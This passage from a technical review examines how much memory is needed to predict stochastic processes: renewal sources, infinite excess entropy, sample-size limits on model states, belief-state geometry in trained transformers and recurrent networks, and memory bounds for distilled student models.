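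| 10 | 11 | 0.006 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ bits | 6 × 10⁻⁷ bits |

A window of ten symbols has the same loss as the 11-state counter, but it can contain 144 different words. When p and q are unequal, the tail becomes rarer and its members' predictions become more similar as N grows. Each extra state eventually multiplies the loss by (1 − max(p, q))²/(1 − min(p, q)), which is 1/3 in both unequal rows of the table of beliefs.

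No other machine can do much better at p = q = 1/2. A machine with K states has K forecasts, so two of the K + 1 counts from 0 to K must share a nearest forecast. The rarest of these counts has probability (K + 1)/2^(K+2), and the event probabilities of any two differ by at least 1/(2K(K + 1)). The loss is therefore at least 1/[2^(K+4) K² (K + 1)] nats, a bound that also falls exponentially with K.

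This source needs on the order of log(T/ε) states to generate T symbols with a total forecast loss of ε. Its memory in bits therefore grows only as log log(T/ε), compared with log(T/ε) for the two-regime source. For T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 nats, an eight-state counter is enough.

### When an infinite list has finite entropy

The statistical complexity of a renewal process with infinitely many causal states is the entropy of the count:

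C = − Σ [w(n)/(μ + 1)] log₂ [w(n)/(μ + 1)].

For the Simple Nonunifilar Source with p = q = 1/2, this is 2.71 bits, and much heavier tails also give a finite C.

If w(n) = n^(−a) for n ≥ 1, then C is finite if Σ n^(−a) and Σ n^(−a) ln n are both finite. The average gap is finite when the first sum is, and the second sum comes from the logarithm in the entropy. The corresponding integrals from 1 to infinity are 1/(a − 1) and 1/(a − 1)², so by comparison both sums are finite for every a above 1.

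The excess entropy E is smaller. Marzen and Crutchfield (2015) found in *Statistical Signatures of Structural Organization* that the continuous-time version of this process has an excess entropy of ln(a²/(a − 1)) − 1 nats. Recording events in discrete steps cannot add information, so E is at most this value.

| a | C | Upper limit on E |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.43 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 1.5 | 4.21 bits | 0.73 bits |
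| 1.1 | 17.2 bits | 2.15 bits |

Power-law spectra are a conventional sign of long memory, and these processes have them whenever a is below 2. But C and E are both finite when a is between 1 and 2.

The truncation loss falls more slowly with the number of states here than in the Simple Nonunifilar Source. The tail has a probability of order N^(1−a), and its event probabilities lie between 0 and about a/N, so the loss is of order N^(−a). With a = 2, cutting the loss a hundredfold takes ten times as many states, while the Simple Nonunifilar Source with p = q = 1/2 needs only about four extra states.

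A slightly heavier tail makes C infinite. Let w(n) be proportional to 1/(n ln² n) for large n. The average gap is still finite, because the integral of 1/(x ln² x) from 2 to infinity is 1/ln 2. But the entropy contains the sum of

ln n × 1/(n ln² n) = 1/(n ln n),

which grows like ln ln n and has no limit. It grows extremely slowly. Extending the sum from a million counts to 10¹⁰⁰ adds only 2.8, so an infinite C of this kind would be impossible to see in data. E remains finite for this tail, as one can check by putting it into the formula of Marzen and Crutchfield for discrete renewal processes.

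### When the excess entropy is infinite

If E is infinite, every finite memory loses an infinite amount of information about the future, so this loss cannot rank them. Bialek (2020), in *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?*, replaces it with a ratio, the share of the predictive information that a few features of the past capture as the observation time grows. This ratio works for features that are real numbers with unlimited precision, but it is zero for any finite-state memory. The one-step excess loss remains usable because h(L) still approaches the entropy rate, so a long enough window can reduce the loss to any positive target.

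E can be infinite when a source has an unknown constant parameter. In *Signatures of Infinity*, Crutchfield and Marzen (2015) consider a coin whose bias is drawn at random once and then stays fixed. Once the bias is fixed, the tosses have no memory. For a source with k such parameters, M past symbols and N future symbols share about (k/2) ln(MN/(M + N)) nats, which grows without limit as M and N increase. As N goes to infinity, this becomes (k/2) ln M. One more past symbol adds k/(2M) nats, which is the one-step loss after M symbols, so 500 tosses of one coin reduce the loss to 0.001 nats. Crutchfield and Marzen attribute the divergence to non-ergodicity, which here means that a single sequence never shows the other biases.

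Ergodic sources can also have infinite E. Marzen and Crutchfield found that, within the power-law family, E diverges only at a = 1, where it grows as the log log of the block length. The average gap between events is infinite there, so events have a long-run frequency of zero, and the calculation has to assume that an event has occurred.

A renewal process with a finite average gap can also have infinite E. In our own example, w(n) is proportional to 1/(n ln n (ln ln n)²) for large n. The count since the last event and the count to the next one are each usually within a small factor of the current gap's length, so the past and future share the number of doublings k in that length, up to a bounded uncertainty. The probability of k is of order 1/(k ln² k), a distribution with infinite entropy by the sum above. Even so, a counter truncated at N has a one-step loss of order only 1/(N ln N ln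 ln N).

Travers and Crutchfield constructed an ergodic source, the Branching Copy Process, that takes far more memory to predict. It mostly emits 4s. Occasionally it starts an excursion, emitting 0s and 1s with equal probability, and an excursion reaches length i with probability 1/i². It then replays the whole string, writing 2 for 0 and 3 for 1. A predictor that stored the string can predict every replayed symbol. If the predictor's window contains only replayed symbols, 2 and 3 are equally likely.

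A window of t symbols falls entirely within a replay with probability of order 1/t. Travers and Crutchfield used this to prove that the window's one-step loss is at least c/(3600t) bits, where c is a positive constant of the source. The sum of 1/t over all window lengths is infinite, so E is infinite too.

Our own argument from the same structure shows how much memory any predictor needs. A machine with b bits of memory can have stored at most half of any string longer than 2b, and replays of such strings take up a share of the time of order 1/b. Its one-step loss is therefore at least of order 1/b, and storing strings of up to b symbols achieves that order. A loss of δ thus requires on the order of 1/δ bits, compared with log(1/δ) bits for the two-regime source. The entropy of the stored state grows only like log(1/δ) because long strings are rare, so many machines sharing one store would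 need far less memory each.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, distinguish processes whose predictive information stays finite, grows logarithmically, or grows as a power of the observation time. The coin of unknown bias and the Branching Copy Process belong to the logarithmic class. Dębowski built an ergodic source in the power-law class that works similarly. It writes a random number in binary, emits a run of separators of about the same length, and then repeats the digits. If the number m has weight proportional to 1/(m log^α m), with α between 1 and 2, the information between neighbouring blocks of n symbols grows as n^(2−α). The one-step loss of an n-symbol window then falls only as n^(1−α). With α = 1.5, a window must be 100 times longer to cut the loss tenfold.

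## How many states a finite sample can support

A designer who knows the source can keep adding states until the loss is small enough. But someone who has only N observed symbols must estimate every forecast probability from them, and beyond some number of states, adding more only fits noise in the sample.

### A limit from sampling noise

Marzen and Crutchfield argue that N symbols provide about N separate measurements of the loss, so an estimate of its average is uncertain by about 1/√N. Once a model's loss falls below that level, the data cannot show that a larger model is better. Substituting d = 1/√N into their bounds for windows and belief cells gives

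K ≲ N^(½ min(h₀/λ, dim₀)).

For the two-regime source, the smaller exponent is the window exponent of 0.28, so the number of justified states grows at most as N^0.14. A thousand times more data multiplies the bound by only 2.6.

The bound can also allow far too many states. For the three-state source with an estimated dimension of 1.8, the belief-cell term is N^0.9. With a million symbols, that allows about 250,000 states, each visited four times on average, too few to estimate any forecast well.

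For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, loss falls exponentially with the number of states, so by the same argument the number of justified states should grow as log N.

Marzen and Crutchfield tested this prediction with Bayesian Structural Inference, which computes the probability of each candidate machine given the data. The number of possible machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so they searched only eventually geometric renewal machines, such as the truncated counter. They gave each machine with K states a prior weight proportional to e^(−βK) and used a uniform prior (α = 1) for its transition probabilities. They generated data from the source with p = q = 1/2 and averaged the number of states over the posterior. A regression of the logarithm of this average on log log N had a slope of about 1, as expected if the number of states is proportional to log N.

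The test is narrow because the candidate list already contained the right kind of machine, so the method only had to choose its size. Marzen and Crutchfield report that the constant of proportionality depends on α and β, so the experiment does not establish how many states a given sample supports. The power law remains untested for sources with uncountably many causal states, such as the two-regime source.

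### Comparing models on the same data

The 1/√N argument treats each model's loss as a separate measurement. But two models scored on the same symbols share most of their noise, so the difference between their scores can be measured much more precisely. If a model's forecasts lose a small δ nats per symbol against the true ones, the log ratio of the two probabilities has a mean of δ and a variance of about 2δ per symbol. After N symbols, the true model's log-likelihood is higher by about Nδ, with a standard deviation of about √(2Nδ). The difference therefore stands out from the noise when N is a few times 1/δ, rather than the 1/δ² that the 1/√N argument implies.

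For the two-regime source, a machine that stores only the last symbol loses 0.0051 nats, which equals 1/√N at N = 38,000. In a paired comparison, the loss equals one standard deviation after about 400 symbols and three after about 3,500.

What limits the number of states is the cost of estimating their forecasts. For a binary source, a state visited n times has a forecast that loses about 1/(2n) nats each time the machine uses it. A state of probability π has about πN visits, so it adds π × 1/(2πN) = 1/(2N) to the average loss, whatever π is. A machine with K states therefore loses

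K/(2N) + (its loss with exact forecasts) nats per symbol.

Our calculations in the table apply this to the small machines already described for the two-regime source, assuming that the update rules are known and only the forecasts have to be estimated.

| Symbols N | Fewest states with a loss below 1/√N | States with the least total loss | That total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.015 nats |
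| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.0025 nats |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 0.0004 nats |
| 100,000 | 3 | 10 | 0.00006 nats |

The best number of states K grows by a factor of about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in the sample size N. This matches the growth predicted from the quantization dimension d. If the loss with exact forecasts falls as K^(−2/d), the total loss is smallest when K is proportional to N^(d/(d+2)), which is N^0.2 for d = 0.50.

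The Bayesian experiment could not have distinguished a resolution of 1/√N from one of 1/N. Its loss falls exponentially with K, so both resolutions give a number of states proportional to log N, with constants that differ by a factor of two.

### Correcting for fitted noise

An estimate of predictive information from a small sample is usually too high, because some pasts and futures coincide by chance. Still and colleagues correct for this when they compress pasts into states. They slide a window along the data, count how often each past occurs with each future, and find the best grouping of pasts into K states. From the information that this grouping appears to carry about the future, they subtract

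(F − 1) K / (2M ln 2) bits,

where F is the number of possible futures and M is the number of window positions. They then choose the K with the highest corrected value. If the future is a single binary symbol, F is 2 and the correction is K/(2M) nats, the same as the estimation cost above.

They tested the method on series of 100 symbols, with pasts of three symbols and futures of two. That gives M = 96 and F = 4, so the correction is 0.023 bits per state. For the Golden Mean Process, a binary source that never emits two 0s in a row, the method gave two states, the correct number, and an estimated statistical complexity of 0.938 bits, where the true value is 0.918. For the Even Process, whose true value is also 0.918 bits, it gave three states and an estimate of 1.30 bits. Short windows produce this extra state even when the probabilities are exact, so the correction cannot remove it.

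The Golden Mean test is easier than it looks, because that process forbids many words. Splitting its two states into all five possible three-symbol pasts adds 5/(2M) nats of apparent information on average through chance coincidences, but raises the correction by 9/(2M), so the smaller model scores better. The two-regime source allows every word, and splitting its two last-symbol states into eight three-symbol pasts adds about 0.135 bits of spurious information at M = 96, more than the source's entire excess entropy of 0.125 bits. The correction also rises by 0.135 bits, so the two models score almost equally, although the larger one would predict new data much worse.

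To select the best predictor of new data, one has to subtract the overestimate twice, because the noise that inflates a model's score on the sample also worsens its forecasts by about the same amount. Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for model selection, uses this doubled penalty.

### Learning the source instead of a table

Estimating a separate forecast for every state ignores what the states have in common. In the two-regime source, four probabilities determine every belief state: two for switching and two for the alarm. Estimating them adds about 4/(2N) nats of loss, or 0.0002 at N = 10,000. The belief update can then define a rounding machine with any number of states. The sample limits the accuracy of the forecasts but not the number of states, although adding states to reduce the rounding loss far below 2/N is not worthwhile.

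Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, determined how well any method can do without knowing the probabilities. Their predictor sees n symbols and forecasts the next one, and they compare it with a predictor that knows the source. They score it by its average extra log loss on the worst source in a class. For hidden Markov models with k states and ℓ symbols, the best possible score for long samples is, up to a constant factor,

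(kℓ/n) log(n/kℓ) + (k²/n) log(n/k²).

With k and ℓ fixed, this guarantee is of order (log n)/n. It requires no mixing assumption and holds even when different parameters produce the same process. The best earlier guarantee, from Sharan and colleagues' window method, was of order 1/log n for a somewhat different measure of loss.

The method uses a universal compressor, which assigns probabilities to sequences without knowing the source. Its redundancy is the number of extra bits it uses as a result. Han and colleagues use the compressor to forecast the next symbol from the last t symbols for every t from 1 to n, then average the forecasts. The loss is at most the redundancy divided by n, plus a term for the older symbols left out of each forecast. The second term is a sum of the same gaps that add up to the excess entropy, so it is at most (log k)/n.

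The logarithm in the rate comes from difficult sources. Han and colleagues prove their lower bound by adding a hidden state that emits an uninformative symbol and that the process rarely leaves, so the useful part of the sample may have any length from 1 to n. Averaging a loss of 1/t over those lengths gives (log n)/n.

The optimal method takes n^O(k² + kℓ) steps, which is polynomial for a fixed small model but impractical for a large one. For larger models, Han and colleagues give a polynomial-time method based on windows, with a loss of order (log k)(log ℓ)/log n. They also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can do much better once k grows slightly faster than log n.

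### Unknown renewal sources

A renewal source has no fixed number of parameters, because its gaps can follow any distribution with a finite average. Han and colleagues proved that the best worst-case loss for such sources is of order 1/√n. For example, suppose the gaps are spread over all lengths up to about √n. The sample contains about √n gaps, and each length occurs about once. The learner therefore knows little about the distribution and loses a roughly constant amount per gap, or 1/√n per symbol. An exact predictor for this source needs about √n states, and the sample is too short to estimate their forecasts.

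Their optimal predictor for this class was too slow to use, and they left open whether a polynomial-time one exists. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Minimax Prediction for Stationary Renewal Processes*, found one that takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations. A renewal source gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same first event, last event and collection of gap lengths, so the predictor groups these sequences together and gives every such group equal weight. The difficult step is adding up the weights of all possible continuations of the observed symbols, since the last gap may not have ended yet. Chen and Ma do this by tracking only the length and number of future gaps, without listing every possible collection.

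Scoring only the two sequences that are one symbol longer would be much simpler, but it gives a forecast of 1/2 after a sample with no events, even when the true chance of an event is almost zero.

At n = 10,000, their bound guarantees a loss below 0.03 nats, but the computation is slow. Their Python program took 0.12 seconds for a sequence of 64 symbols, so at cubic growth it would need more than five days for 10,000. On the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a counter with about log N states would do much better, with an estimation loss of order (log N)/N, but only because its user has assumed that the event probability levels off quickly.

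### Predictive states of low dimension

Hidden Markov models and renewal processes are specific classes, but Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, assume only that some state vector summarises the past, that a fixed rule updates it with each observation, and that it determines the distribution of the next observation. They prove that such a state determines the distribution of the entire future.

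The state is hidden, so a learner needs a substitute it can estimate. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi use random features of the future, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the next few observations plus a random phase. A regression can estimate each feature's expected value given the past. If the states form a set of dimension p, 2p + 1 or more of these expected values identify the state with probability one.

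The theorem has three conditions:

- The state space is a closed, bounded set that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe.
- Different states give different laws for the next few observations.
- The law of those observations varies smoothly with the state, in the strong sense of being real analytic.

A fractal set of beliefs, such as a Cantor set, fails the first condition because polynomial conditions on a line can only describe finitely many points and intervals. The theorem still covers the two-regime source if we take the state space to be the whole interval from 0.218 to 0.782, which contains every belief. The chance of a 1, 0.1 + 0.8u, distinguishes all points in the interval, and p is 1, so three features are enough. Only one is needed for this source, because the expected value of any feature of the next symbol is linear in u. The theorem treats the beliefs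 as one-dimensional, although their box-counting dimension is 0.54, so it doesn't use the dimension that governs the size of a finite memory.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi also prove convergence rates for a two-stage estimator. A recurrent neural network first learns to predict the random features, and a second network turns those predictions into a mixture of Gaussian distributions for the next observation. The rates require the past to lose influence exponentially fast, smooth update functions, and observations with a probability density that stays above a positive constant. The last requirement excludes every source with a finite alphabet, including all the examples above. The guarantee for forecasts beyond the training data also assumes a bound on the recurrent network's error that they do not prove.

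The rates improve as the number of features falls to 2p + 1, the smallest number the theorem allows, but they are very slow. For one-dimensional observations, features of one future step, and update functions with two bounded derivatives, one term of the error bound falls only as N^(−0.031) with three features and N^(−0.006) with 21, ignoring logarithms. These figures assume the most favourable value of the remaining smoothness constant. Even with three features, halving this term would take about four billion times more data. The theorem therefore supports using few features but does not predict the error of a real model.

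The experiments gave mixed support. The baseline was a mixture network that reads a window of recent observations, and the window's maximum length grows with the sample size. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi simulated four processes and measured the distance between the estimated and true densities over 500 test steps, averaged over 100 runs. Two processes had three-dimensional states and observations. The other two had a one-dimensional state behind ten-dimensional observations, where compression should help most. The two methods performed about equally well.

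On real data their method was clearly better. They used 41 measurements of the posture and movement of one *C. elegans* worm over 3,395 time steps, tested on the last 250 steps, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Three features, the fewest they tried, gave the best predictions. They cautiously interpret this as a sign that the worm's past can be compressed into very few dimensions. Three features would match a one-dimensional state, but a smaller model is also less able to fit noise in a short series. The experiment covers only one worm and one test period, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

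## Neural predictors with limited capacity

The recurrent network that Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi trained stores a list of real numbers, rather than one of K labels, and recomputes them after each observation. For a source with m hidden states, m − 1 real numbers can represent any belief exactly, and the two-regime source needs only the single number u. An infinite set of beliefs is therefore not an obstacle to a network in itself. In practice, a network loses accuracy because it rounds its numbers, has too few of them, or is given too short a stretch of the past.

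### Precision, dimensions and context

Suppose a network stores u as a 32-bit floating-point number and makes no other error. Between 1/2 and 1 these numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, and below 1/2 they are closer together, so each rounding moves u by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. Each update multiplies the existing error by at most 0.8, so the total error stays below 3 × 10⁻⁸/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. By the chi-squared bound, the one-step excess loss is below 10⁻¹³ nats. Over a trillion symbols, the total excess loss is below 0.1 nats.

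Coarser storage increases the loss only slightly. With 256 evenly spaced values, which take eight bits, the same argument limits the one-step loss to about 0.0003 nats. Random noise has an effect similar to rounding. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturbs u after every update, the loss is at most about 0.001 nats per symbol.

Rounding removes the fine levels of the Cantor set of beliefs. For this source, each update shrinks differences in belief by 2.4 bits on average, so 24 bits of precision can typically distinguish pasts only by about their last ten symbols. The loss figures show that the missing levels matter little for prediction. A generator that rounds its belief needs only 3.3 more bits per coordinate to keep the same total forecast loss over a sequence 100 times longer.

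With unlimited precision, the number of coordinates would hardly matter either, because one real number can hold two others by alternating their digits. But a network updates its numbers with simple arithmetic, which cannot easily work on such a code. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a finite version of this limitation for one-layer state-space models, recurrent networks in which each token applies a linear map and a shift to the state. A state of w numbers with p bits each has 2^(pw) possible values, and so does a single number with pw bits. But the wide state allows 2^(p(w² + w)) different updates, while the single number allows only 2^(2pw). For two 8-bit numbers, these counts are 2⁴⁸ and 2³², so no general translation from the wide machine to the narrow one can exist. The lower bound for K-state predictors depends only on the number of states,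 so it is the same for both machines.

Some belief sets need far fewer than m − 1 coordinates. Two copies of the two-regime source have four joint regimes, so a belief over them would normally require three numbers. If the copies are independent, the joint belief is the product of the beliefs about each copy, and two numbers determine it.

A faulty line between the sources and the observer destroys the product. Suppose that half the time the line replaces the pair of symbols with a random pair. An observer who starts with even beliefs and then receives a 1 from each copy should assign these probabilities to the regimes that emitted them:

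| Regimes of the two copies | Exact probability | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| both 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| both 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If the first regime is 1, the line was probably working, so the other symbol is also more credible. Two numbers can store only the separate beliefs, 0.70 for each copy, which loses 0.025 bits of information about the pair.

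Context length matters most for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer forecasts from a fixed maximum number of recent tokens, so it can do no better than a window predictor of that length. A context of eight symbols allows at most 510 different pasts from the two-regime source, which again reduces an infinite set of beliefs to a finite one, with at most 510 members. The window loss at that length is still only around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. But for the version of the Even Process that emits a 0 only once in a hundred steps from state A, a context of eight would lose nearly all the excess entropy.

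### Belief states inside trained networks

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the context. In each layer, attention adds a weighted sum of information from earlier positions to each vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for exact beliefs in these vectors. They used a source from the Mess3 family, which includes the three-state sources with estimated dimensions of 1.8 and 1.9. In this version, each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and stays put with probability 0.9. They trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per position to predict the next symbol in sequences of ten, then used linear regression to map its vectors to the exact beliefs. The mapped points reproduced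 the fractal shape of the belief set. A regression fitted to a fifth of the inputs worked on the rest, while one fitted to shuffled beliefs mapped every input to the centre.

The mean squared error of the map was about 0.0004, so a typical point was about 0.02 from the correct belief. The experiment therefore confirms the fractal down to details of about that size, but cannot show whether the network distinguishes finer ones.

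Results on a second source show that the vectors encode more than the next-symbol forecast. This source repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer passes through 36 beliefs about the source's hidden state, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between forecasts. The beliefs were represented across all the layers together, not in any single layer.

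For a recurrent network, optimal prediction requires this, since the network's state is its only record of the past. No such theorem covers transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without a linear map of the beliefs. Training therefore tends to produce the linear map, but prediction does not require it.

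Some processes have no finite hidden Markov model, yet a few real numbers still summarise their past exactly. These numbers follow the same kind of update as a belief, but they need not be probabilities. One example is the Bloch Walk, a process over four symbols that a single quantum bit can generate. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on the Bloch Walk, on Mess3 and on two further processes without a finite hidden Markov model. Every network had four layers of 64 units, used 32-bit numbers and took eight symbols as input.

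The angles between representations in transformers and LSTMs (a widely used recurrent network) matched those in the exact geometry with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. For the Bloch Walk, the beliefs of a 64-state Markov approximation would also have fitted into 64 units, but they matched the networks much worse, with an R² of 0.42 to 0.56.

Riechers and colleagues write that no finite classical circuit could predict this process. This is true of exact prediction for sequences of every length. Their networks read eight symbols and store 32-bit numbers, so each one is a finite classical machine that approximates the process. The experiment shows that training finds a low-dimensional representation rather than a long list of states.

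### What attention does to the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, and the effect of each symbol depends on the belief before it. An attention layer instead adds up contributions from all positions at once. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a small network reconciles the two. They trained one-layer transformers with 64 numbers per position on Mess3 sources, using about 15 million tokens for each.

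The attention layer starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each symbol, computed as if that symbol were the only one seen. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the weight of a symbol n places back falls as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The feed-forward network then maps the resulting points to nearly the correct belief set.

Applying the same rule to the two-regime source shows how much bending this can take. A single 1 raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.74, a correction of 0.24, and each later step multiplies the correction by 0.6. By our calculation:

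| Symbols read | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 11 | 0.884 | 0.777 |
| 1111 | 1.022 | 0.782 |
| 001 | 0.510 | 0.632 |
| 110 | 0.490 | 0.368 |
| 1110 | 0.542 | 0.371 |

Four 1s give a sum above 1, which cannot be a probability. The rule counts the same evidence several times, because a second 1 adds little information to the first. The sum is also higher after 1110 than after 001, although the exact belief is much lower after 1110, so no increasing function of the sum can correct the order.

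A trained network can avoid this by keeping the latest symbol in a separate direction of its vector, or by using more layers. Still, the example suggests where the rule should fail, and the measurements are consistent with this. Piotrowski and colleagues found a close match when each state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Symbols in this range are weak clues to the state, since at 1/3 they carry no information. The match gradually worsened as the probability moved further outside the range.

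One limit of the architecture is unrelated to memory size. If x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol's influence changes sign with every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of weights, failed to produce the correct belief set in these cases. Two heads succeeded, one handling the positive contributions and the other the negative ones. With two heads, a single layer predicted well at every setting tested.

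### Too few dimensions

*Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2025) measured the effect of too few dimensions on data from a source with 64 hidden states and 128 symbols. It tested Belief Net, a trainable version of the exact belief update, with between 4 and 256 hidden states. Loss on new data was lowest with at least 64 hidden states. With 64, the model's 12,352 parameters are the entries of the transition table, the emission table and the starting belief.

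A small transformer with 16 numbers per position and 9,264 parameters predicted about as well as Belief Net with 64 states. The transformer can use its whole context at every step, so the width of one vector does not measure its memory, and the result does not show that 16 coordinates are enough for the belief.

The limit is clearer in a recurrent agent. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (2025) trained agents on a gambling task with two-dimensional beliefs and varied the width of the layer that carries the state from 1 to 32. Too narrow a layer reduced the rewards and distorted the beliefs, while extra width did no harm. The failures included a width of 2, the theoretical minimum, so the agents needed slightly more.

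Whether a network has enough dimensions also depends on how it arranges them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five independent processes, three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walks, into a single token with 432 possible values. Each process has three hidden dimensions, so a joint belief can vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, the joint belief is the product of five separate beliefs. Two numbers describe each of these, so 10 numbers determine the joint belief.

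The main experiments used four-layer networks with a vector of 120 numbers at each position. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these vectors, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Networks with 480 numbers per position, enough for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. Narrow recurrent networks behaved the same way, but wider ones spread the variation over more dimensions.

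This result rules out a general form of a 2024 conjecture by Shai and colleagues, who suggested that a model with minimal loss needs as many dimensions as the smallest generator has states. Here the joint generator has 243 dimensions, but ten numbers per position are enough to reach minimal loss.

Shai and colleagues then replaced the token with a random one some fraction of the time, as in the example of the faulty line, so ten dimensions were no longer enough for exact prediction. At every noise level, the vectors still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later spread into more dimensions and recovered the missing accuracy when the noise was strong, but stayed near ten when it was weak. Shai and colleagues conclude that training favours separate parts even when this makes predictions less accurate. The share of variation is an imperfect guide to the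 lost accuracy, though, because the remaining 5 per cent can carry information about how the parts are related.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that if beliefs about two processes start as a product, they remain a product even when the processes respond to each other's outputs. Transformers trained on such a pair represented a separate set of beliefs for each process.

For large language models, all this is still conjecture. Shai and colleagues expected the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, which would force a model to compress them. They add that splitting the world into parts takes exponentially fewer dimensions, so the largest models should be under extreme pressure to do so. Testing either idea directly would require the exact beliefs, which nobody can compute for ordinary text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry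 In-Context* (2026) avoids this problem by giving language models sequences from known hidden Markov models. Because the context is finite, it compares the models with only part of each belief set.

### Recurrent networks and the trade-off curve

A network with enough capacity may still fail to learn the right states. Marzen and Crutchfield (2022), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, tested this on binary sources with at most four causal states, for which exact prediction needs very little memory. They generated 5,000 symbols from each source, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They compared logistic regression on the last few symbols, reservoir computers (recurrent networks with fixed random connections and a trained output layer), and LSTMs.

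The score was the probability of guessing the next symbol correctly. This score and the entropy of the guesses were compared with the curve of best possible trade-offs between the two. The 2021 correction does not affect this curve because the penalty for a wrong guess is fixed in advance.

The Even Process gives the clearest case, because one recurrent unit can predict it exactly. Let h be 0 in state A and 1 in state B. The update

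h′ = x(1 − h)

resets h to 0 after a 0 and flips it after a 1, which is all an observer needs. An LSTM can copy this rule with suitable weights. The trained LSTMs came close to the best accuracy, while the other two methods were up to about 13 per cent worse. Across all the sources, LSTMs were closer to the curve but less accurate than the simpler methods, apparently because they fitted noise in the short sample. All three methods sometimes fell short of the best accuracy by as much as 50 per cent.

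Bayesian Structural Inference found the right machine almost every time with far less data, again from a list of candidates that included it.

The test measures learning from a small sample and gives little information about memory. The entropy of the guesses measures how many bits it takes, on average, to send them to someone else, and a network may store much more than that internally. Scoring guesses also misses most of the improvement from extra states. In the two-regime source, the latest symbol always has at least a 60 per cent chance of repeating, so the best guess is always a repeat. A machine with one bit of memory is right 69.2 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a predictor that tracks the full belief.

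### A student distilled from a language model

Engineers often use distillation, training a small recurrent or state-space model (the student) to imitate a larger language model (the teacher). Feng and Meng apply their lower bound to distillation without assuming that the teacher is a hidden Markov model or that its output is stationary.

Fix a prompt. At step j of the continuation, the teacher's distribution for the next token depends on the tokens it has already produced. Let Mⱼ(K) be the smallest mean squared distance from these distributions to K fixed ones, in total variation. If the student's prompt and output tokens determine its state, and it keeps b bits between tokens, it has at most K = 2^b forecasts at each step. Adding up the one-step losses as before gives

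total forecast loss ≥ 2 [M₀(K) + M₁(K) + … + M_{T−1}(K)] nats.

The b bits must include everything that lasts from one token to the next: all recurrent layers, buffers and attention caches. The student's architecture and training make no difference. If the average of the Mⱼ(K) is at least cK^(−2/d), a total loss of at most ε requires

b ≥ (d/2) log₂(2cT/ε).

With a budget of a nats per token, the requirement is (d/2) log₂(2c/a), regardless of length. The exponent d is a quantization dimension of the teacher's forecasts. Nobody has measured d for a language model. A teacher with finite memory and precision can make only finitely many different forecasts, so the power law can hold only up to some K.

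We can, however, give a rough upper limit on d by an argument of our own. A transformer computes its next-token distribution from the last vector of the residual stream by a linear map and a fixed normalisation. If that vector has w numbers, the distributions lie on a surface of at most w dimensions, so d is at most w. The constant c is at most 1, because no total variation distance exceeds 1. For w = 4,096, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 nats, the bound is at most about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. A student whose state holds a million 16-bit numbers has 16 million bits, so this bound could not show that that state is too small.

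A student may need much more memory than the bound implies, because the bound doesn't account for what the student must remember to choose the right forecast. Suppose the teacher outputs 1,000 random bits and then repeats them. At each step it has at most two different forecasts, so the bound is zero for any student with two or more states. But after the first 1,000 bits, the student must have the whole string in memory to predict the rest. With b bits of memory, it loses at least 1,000 − b bits in total.

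The bound must also be computed separately for each prompt if the student can reread its prompt, whereas pooling the teacher's forecasts over prompts is correct if the student must first compress the prompt into its state. Suppose the prompt is one fair random bit, which the teacher repeats. A student that can reread the prompt needs only one internal state and makes no error. Pooling over both prompts would give two certain, opposite distributions. The best single forecast is 50/50, at a squared distance of 1/4 from each, so the formula would give this student a false lower bound of 1/2 nat on its loss.

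An experimenter can measure the total loss by summing the student's one-step losses on text generated by the teacher. This sum is exact only if the student updates its own state throughout the text. Scoring the student on ordinary text, or giving it the teacher's cache, measures a different quantity. The bound also does not apply to a student that keeps private random choices, such as the simulator that draws a hidden regime once.

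### Compressing the attention cache

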